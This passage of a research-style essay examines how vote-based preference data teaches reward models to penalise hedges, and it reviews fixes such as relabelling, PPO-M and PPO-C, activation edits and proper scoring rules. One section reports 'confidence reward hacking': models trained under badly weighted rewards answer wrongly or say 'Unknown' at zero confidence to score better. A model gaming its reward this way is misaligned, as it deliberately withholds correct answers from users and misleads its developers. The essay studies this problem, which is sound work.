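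On four SHP subreddits the differences were smaller. The average was 53.9% with the original vote labels, 55.8% with the small model's labels and 56.6% with its labels and weights. The judge, SteamSHP, and the small model had both learned from SHP's votes, so the result mainly shows that the method produces responses that vote-trained models score highly. In a circular test like this, dropping hedges could count as an improvement.

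The small model can also exaggerate what it learned. Suppose it trains on the hypothetical forum's votes and can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It will label the plain answer as better in every mixed pair, so the plain answers' share of wins rises from 65% to 100%. Those pairs get a weight of 0.30 and pairs with matching wording get a weight of 0, so the larger model learns only to prefer plain answers. A real small model would use many other features, and hedging might then decide only close pairs, which have little weight.

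The researchers tested a different bias by flipping labels in the small model's training data so that it favoured harmful responses. As the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting, and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it. Weighting made this drop smaller, but the larger model still picked up the bias.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, do nearly the reverse. They keep the original labels but select the pairs that are hardest for an existing model. The more preference training raised a comment's probability under a language model, the higher its implicit reward. They keep the 10% of pairs in which the preferred comment's advantage in implicit reward is smallest.

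A reward model trained on this tenth of SHP scored 70.6% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, compared with 70.1% for the full dataset and 68.8% for a random tenth. RewardBench is independent of SHP's votes, so it avoids the circularity of using SteamSHP. However, these scores don't show how hedges affect the rewards the model assigns.

Qi and colleagues count negative advantages as the smallest, so their selection starts with the pairs in which their model scores the losing comment furthest above the winner, although they describe the selected pairs as borderline cases. If that model gives hedged comments lower scores, the selection would favour pairs in which the hedged comment still won the vote, and a reward model trained on them might penalize hedges less or even reward them. Two methods that both improve on the full dataset could therefore have opposite effects on hedging.

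### Keeping only strictly moderated forums

Selecting whole subreddits could remove one cause of the penalty, the difference in accuracy between plain and hedged answers. If moderators removed every wrong answer, plain and hedged answers would be equally accurate, and voters who ignored tone would split their votes evenly. Any remaining penalty would come from voters' taste or from other differences between the comments. But with no wrong answers left in the pairs, the reward model could no longer learn from the labels to prefer correct ones.

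AskHistorians is the obvious subreddit to filter for. Gilbert's *I run the world's largest historical outreach project* describes it as a public scholarship site run with the help of volunteer moderators. It supplies 3,541 (0.9%) of SHP's pairs, of which 3,264 are for training. If 12% of those training pairs differ clearly in hedging, a reward model would have about 390 examples of how voters treat hedges, which is too few to distinguish a 54% win rate from an even split reliably.

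The test set has only 164 pairs, so a measured accuracy of 70% could easily be off by seven points. Adding the forums for science, physics, anthropology and social science would raise the total to 34,515 pairs, about 9% of SHP, but these forums qualify only if their moderators were strict enough. A reward model trained on these forums might also do poorly elsewhere, since Stanford researchers found that preferences learned on one subreddit transfer badly to unrelated ones. For example, the way historians hedge about sources and dates may have little bearing on baking advice.

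### Same votes, different facts

In the askbaking thread, Ben blamed the oven and got 90 points, while Ana blamed the yeast and got 40. Two versions of this thread could have the same words, scores and posting times even if the oven was too cool in one and the yeast was dead in the other. A score-ratio threshold, a length or hedge filter, and a soft label would each treat the two versions identically, because they use no information beyond the words, scores and posting times.

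A language model that selects or relabels pairs adds outside knowledge, and it might identify the right answer to a question about the capital of Mauritania, but it has no information about what happened in this kitchen. Filtering can therefore remove a correlation between hedging and votes without showing which comment was true. Without that information, a reward model can learn to ignore "I think", but not to favour it when the claim that follows is likely to be wrong.

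## Relabelling by correctness and rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers need information about the loaf beyond the votes and the wording to tell the thread in which Ana was right from the one in which Ben was. If they can check answers, they can relabel preference pairs so that a hedge is preferred only when the claim is wrong. They can also reward a language model directly for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy. Researchers have tried versions of both, mostly with numerical confidence instead of hedges, and mostly on questions with known answers.

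### Four versions of one answer

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Mauritania. A developer writes a right answer and a wrong one in two wordings each, and a reward model learns these scores:

| Wording | Nouakchott (right) | Nouadhibou (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: "It's…" | 2 | −2 |
| Hedged: "I think it's…" | 1 | −1 |

The four versions make six pairs. In the two pairs that compare wordings of the same answer, the preferred versions are plain "Nouakchott" and hedged "Nouadhibou". In the other four, the right answer is preferred whatever its wording. Fein and colleagues used the same ranking to judge reward models, but here it supplies the training labels.

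With these scores, hedging pays whenever the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. In general, if a hedge costs a points when the answer is right and gains b points when it is wrong, hedging pays whenever the chance of being right is below:

b / (a + b)

Readers may want a warning well before the chance of an error reaches 50%. Making b four times as large as a moves the threshold to 80%. Developers could do this with soft labels like those in the previous section. A label of 0.62 for the plain version of a right answer gives a gap of about 0.5, and a label of 0.88 for the hedged version of a wrong answer gives a gap of about 2.

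How well this works on new questions depends on how accurately the reward model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it classifies 80% of each correctly, and the training data contain equal numbers of both. Among answers it classifies as right, the plain version wins 80% of the pairs that compare wordings, so it scores ln(4), or about 1.39, higher than the hedged version. Among answers it classifies as wrong, the hedged version has the same advantage. If the model's classifications are no better than chance, the two wordings get equal scores.

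If developers relabel existing comments and 65% of them are right, plain wording wins 65% of the pairs that compare wordings. A reward model that can't recognise right answers then learns a hedge penalty of 0.62, the same penalty it would learn from the hypothetical forum's votes. Developers can avoid this by writing one right and one wrong answer to every question, which keeps the two balanced.

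Rewriting can also introduce differences unrelated to hedging. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlate weakly with how typical a text is of particular language models' writing. If a language model adds the hedge and the plain version is a person's original comment, the reward model may learn to recognise the rewriter's style. It would be safer to have the same language model write both versions and to check that only the commitment changed.

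The closest existing work expresses confidence in each sentence with a number instead of a hedge. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write long factual answers, and a second model compared each sentence with supporting evidence and scored its accuracy from 0 to 10. The two texts in each preference pair contained the same sentences and differed only in their confidence ratings. The preferred text used each sentence's accuracy score as its rating, and the other used a different score chosen at random. The labels could therefore reward only the match between confidence and accuracy. Models trained this way, or with a related reward described below, were better calibrated than the alternatives on three sets of questions.

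### What happens if every hedge wins

Zhou and colleagues discuss swapping labels in existing preference datasets, a correction that would take fewer resources. They expect this could reduce overconfidence but warn that it might introduce new biases nobody has identified yet.

If developers swap the label on every plain-versus-hedged pair from the hypothetical forum, the 0.62 penalty for hedging becomes an equal bonus for every hedge, whether or not the claim is right. With β = 0.2, a language model that starts by hedging half its answers would end up hedging about 96% of them. Readers would see "I think" on nearly every answer, so the phrase would no longer help them decide which ones to look up.

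Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a length penalty made a language model's responses shorter, as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A developer who used a length penalty to correct SHP's bias towards long comments could therefore make the confidence problem worse.

Lamparth also proves that a successful correction, one that shifts the bias elsewhere, and one that overshoots can all get identical scores on a fixed set of test responses. This is true of any score, including accuracy and win rate. To tell these corrections apart, developers would have to examine what the language model writes after training with the corrected reward, including how often it hedges on right and wrong answers.

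### Treating preferred answers as right

Checking answers takes a lot of work, so in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the preference label in place of a correctness check. They first added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to responses from RewardBench. Reward models consistently scored the same response higher with a high-confidence line than with a low-confidence one, even when the benchmark marks that response as the worse of its pair. The test compared high confidence with low, so it can't show whether the models reward high confidence or penalize low confidence.

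Their first correction, PPO-M, is further training for an existing reward model. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a common algorithm for training a language model with a reward.) The researchers made four versions of each preference pair by giving both responses a random high score, from 7 to 10, and a random low one, from 0 to 3. The reward model then minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(other, low) − r(other, high))

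The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses, and the second trains it to favour low confidence on the others. The labels match those in the Nouakchott example, except that they depend on which response was preferred rather than which was right.

This substitution is the main weakness for vote-derived pairs. The researchers used about 2,500 pairs from each of twelve datasets, including SHP, for which they set a threshold of 50 points on the difference between the two scores. Ben's 90 points and Ana's 40 are exactly that far apart. The method would teach the reward model to favour high confidence on Ben's comment and low confidence on Ana's, even in the version of the thread where the yeast was dead. Leng and colleagues recognised a related problem in mathematics. They dropped pairs with similar scores because both responses often reached the same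 answer, and rewarding low confidence in one of them would be misleading.

Their second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the stated confidence from a response, scores what remains, and compares that score r with a running average of recent scores:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average score is 1. A response that scores 3 receives a reward of 4.6 if the language model stated a confidence of 0.9, and 1.8 if it stated 0.2. A response that scores −1 receives −2.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 at a confidence of 0.2. If the reward model were trained on votes, the language model would learn to state how popular its answer is likely to be.

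The table shows results for Llama 3 when it answered without explaining its reasoning. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so 0 is ideal.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
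| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. Asking for confidence during training without correcting the reward increased the error, to 0.222 on CommonsenseQA. But the corrections did little on GSM8K, where the problem was most severe. The model answered only about one question in nine correctly, and its stated confidence was still close to 100%.

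A lower calibration error also doesn't mean the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 77% of the time and always states 77% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence won't help anyone find the errors. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut the calibration error by almost three quarters, yet stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than before, scoring 0.58 both times on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

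Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. On TruthfulQA, the adapted method lowered a Mistral model's calibration error from 0.291 to 0.104. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs lowered it to 0.212, so about 40% of the improvement came from the additional training rather than the confidence labels.

### Removing the hedge from a reward model's activations

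Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations h of any new text:

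new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. Suppose p and h each have only two numbers, with p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. At full strength (α = 1), the new activations are (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product with p is 0, so the score no longer depends on this direction.

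Hedging a correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the edit almost eliminated that loss. After the edit, the leading Skywork model scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 60% of the time, up from 5%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The reward models still responded to hedges after the edit. When the leading Skywork model had ranked the answers correctly, it scored the right answer higher without hedges than with them in 59 to 74% of cases, depending on the benchmark. When it had ranked them wrongly, it did so in only 23 to 51%. The edit seems to have removed a general bias against hedging that had hidden this more useful pattern.

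The researchers also tried to make a reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) better match whether the model had identified the right answer. To do this, they removed three other directions, one for each label. The table shows the resulting correlations.

| Reward model | Unedited | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
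| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

At full strength, the correlation more than doubled for the larger Qwen model but fell by more than half for the two Llama models, which had started with the highest correlations. The edit probably removed useful information along with the bias. The drop did not occur at half strength, and at one and a half times full strength, no model's correlation exceeded 0.06. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the strength, even though finding the directions for hedging takes only pairs of texts.

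Developers could try the hedging edit on a reward model trained on votes, since the edit doesn't depend on where the labels came from. But the researchers built their direction from a single hedging phrase, so it might miss warnings that are worded differently.

### Why it pays to state 60%

A scoring rule compares stated confidence with what turned out to be true. The rule is proper if, on average, stating the true probability gives the best score. The Brier score is a common example. If q is the stated confidence, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is:

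Brier score = (q − outcome)²

For a language model that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is:

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = (q − 0.6)² + 0.24

The squared term disappears when q is 0.6, so the model does best by stating 60%. A penalty equal to the plain difference between confidence and outcome looks similar but has a different effect:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier score | Average plain difference |
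|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the plain difference, the same model does best by claiming certainty. PPO-C has this weakness too, because its reward is linear in stated confidence. If a response is more likely to score a given amount above the running average than the same amount below it, full confidence earns the highest expected reward.

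### Adding the Brier score to a reward for correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models with a reward that combines accuracy and calibration:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A model that is right with probability p gets the highest average reward by stating q = p, and that average is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.64, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. This encourages the model to give its best answer as well as to state its confidence accurately. A reward for correctness alone doesn't encourage it to admit doubt, because a lucky guess earns as much as a correct answer given with high confidence.

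The researchers tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions were hard to answer from the text. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. Confidence also became better at separating right from wrong answers, with its score rising from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69.

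The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. An error of 0.21 could still mislead someone who took the percentages literally. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score from a reward for correctness, and uses the confidence that a model expresses both while reasoning and in its final answer.

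The second version of *LoVEC* uses a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more severely than the Brier score does. A model that states 99% confidence in a false sentence loses 4.6 points, twice as much as if it had stated 90%. Under the Brier score, it would lose 0.98 points at 99% and 0.81 at 90%. The confidence reward doesn't penalize false sentences to which the model gives low confidence, so the researchers added other rewards to keep the answers informative.

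### When a wrong answer pays better

A proper scoring rule can make a language model worse if nothing else rewards it for being right. Under the Brier score alone, a model that is right 60% of the time loses at least 0.24 points per answer on average, but it loses nothing if it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence in it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. It can also happen when the reward for correctness is too small. If the Brier score counts double, a model that states its true chance p earns an average of:

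p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

An honest attempt averages a negative score when its chance of success is below 50%. At a 30% chance, it averages −0.12 points, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence scores 0. If a logarithmic score replaces the doubled Brier score, deliberate errors score higher than honest attempts on average whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model under these schemes. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing.

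| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model's accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it was giving up on the questions it was least likely to answer correctly. Some of its responses were simply "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. But the same scheme barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another, so we can use the theory to identify schemes that can fail, but not to predict when they will.

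Tan and colleagues also worked out which schemes are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A scheme gives no incentive to answer wrongly, and none to misstate confidence, if:

- f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c at every level of confidence, and neither side is ever positive
- at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one

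Both Brier schemes meet the first condition, but they differ on the second. At zero confidence, the ordinary Brier score gives both right and wrong answers 0, while the doubled version gives a right answer −1 and a wrong one 0.

Giving up is sometimes appropriate. Many people would want a chatbot not to guess a drug dose. But someone whose loaf collapsed may welcome an explanation with a 40% chance of being right, because trying a new packet of yeast costs little. Developers should therefore deliberately choose the confidence level below which a model gives up, rather than inherit it from the weights in a formula.

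Some safe schemes penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. That may be worthwhile, since a few confident errors did more lasting damage than a few unnecessary hedges in the experiments with the imaginary agent Marvin. But the most cautious scheme lowered accuracy on one set of hard mathematics problems from 41.9% to 29.2%, though it lowered accuracy on the other sets by at most a few points.

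### Who can check the answers

All of these rewards depend on checking whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues compared short answers with an answer key. Tan and colleagues' schemes allow only "right" and "wrong", which doesn't suit a forum comment in which eight of ten claims are right. Scoring each sentence separately, as in *LoVEC*, helps with long comments, but the checker needs reliable evidence for every sentence.

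Specialists would have to check the comments on medical and legal questions. At ten minutes each, 2,500 comments would take more than 400 hours. The specialists would also disagree. The three dermatologists who diagnosed skin conditions from Reddit photographs all agreed in only about half the cases.

Random mistakes by checkers pull confidence towards the middle. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers, and a language model has a 90% chance of being right. The checker will mark the model's answer as right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, so a proper scoring rule rewards the model most for stating 74%. Shared mistakes are worse, because if all the checkers believe a kitchen myth, the model gets the highest reward by repeating it with full confidence.

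Sometimes nobody can check whether an answer is correct. A baker can judge whether dead yeast is a plausible cause of a collapsed loaf, but can't examine a loaf thrown away years ago. The best evidence may be a follow-up from the person who asked, such as "new yeast fixed it". SHP excludes replies, as well as any comments by the questioner, so developers would have to return to the original threads to find these follow-ups.

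Checking a small sample may be enough for some purposes. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used 200 questions with known answers to adjust the probabilities that three versions of a language model gave to multiple-choice options. Calibration error fell by 40 to 64% on 800 other questions from the same five subjects. This kind of adjustment happens after the model has produced the probabilities, so it doesn't affect whether the model writes "I think".

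### Questions with no agreed answer

Someone on r/askphilosophy might ask whether free will can exist if earlier events determine every choice. Philosophers disagree, so there is no settled answer to check a stated confidence of 70% against. PPO-M would still produce labels, because it needs only a comment that voters preferred, and it would teach the reward model to favour high confidence in whichever position they liked.

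Some claims in such a comment can be checked. Kant's writings show whether he made a particular argument, and a survey can show whether most philosophers accept a view. Developers could score confidence on those claims and leave the central question out of the training data. The reward model would then learn nothing from these threads about how firmly to state a philosophical position.

Another option is to compare stated confidence with the verdict of a randomly chosen expert. If 60% of experts accept a view, a proper scoring rule makes 60% the best answer. But the number is then the share of experts who agree, and the language model's output should make this clear, because readers could easily mistake the number for the chance that the view is true.

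Someone who writes "I think free will is compatible with determinism" may hold that position firmly and use "I think" to acknowledge that others dispute it. A method that treats every "I think" as a sign of doubt would misclassify this sentence, and might teach a language model to present its own side of a dispute as settled whenever it had strong arguments.

### From percentages to ordinary wording

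These training methods taught models to express confidence as numbers, but forum comments and most chatbot replies express it in words. Zhang and colleagues chose numbers for *LoVEC* because a program can read them easily and they leave the text unchanged. They cite earlier work that trained models to use in their answers phrases such as "I believe", which people may find easier to interpret.

Training a model to give calibrated numbers may not make its wording calibrated. It could write "It's definitely the yeast. Confidence: 40%", and none of the rewards described above would penalize it for saying "definitely". Fein and colleagues' edits also suggest that hedging and confidence labels affect reward models differently. At full strength, removing the hedging direction helped AllenAI's model, but removing the directions for confidence labels made its scores less informative.

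One solution is to translate the numbers into words, for instance by using a plain statement for confidence above 90% and "I think" for 60% to 90%. This would work only if readers interpreted the phrases as the developers intended, and people differ widely over what a word like "possible" means.

Developers could instead score the wording by how readers interpret it. They would show people each version of an answer, ask how likely it seems to be right, and use that figure as q in the Brier score. Suppose readers take "It's Nouakchott" to mean 95% and "I think it's Nouakchott" to mean 70%. The hedge then lowers the score by 0.0875 points when the answer is right and raises it by 0.4125 when it is wrong. By the formula for the four versions, hedging gives a better score on average whenever the chance of being right is below 0.4125 / (0.0875 + 0.4125), or 82.5%, which is halfway between the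 two readings.

This would base the size of each reward on what readers understand, so developers wouldn't have to guess how much to reward a hedge. They would have to measure that understanding separately for each audience, because the effect of a hedge varies by language and setting.
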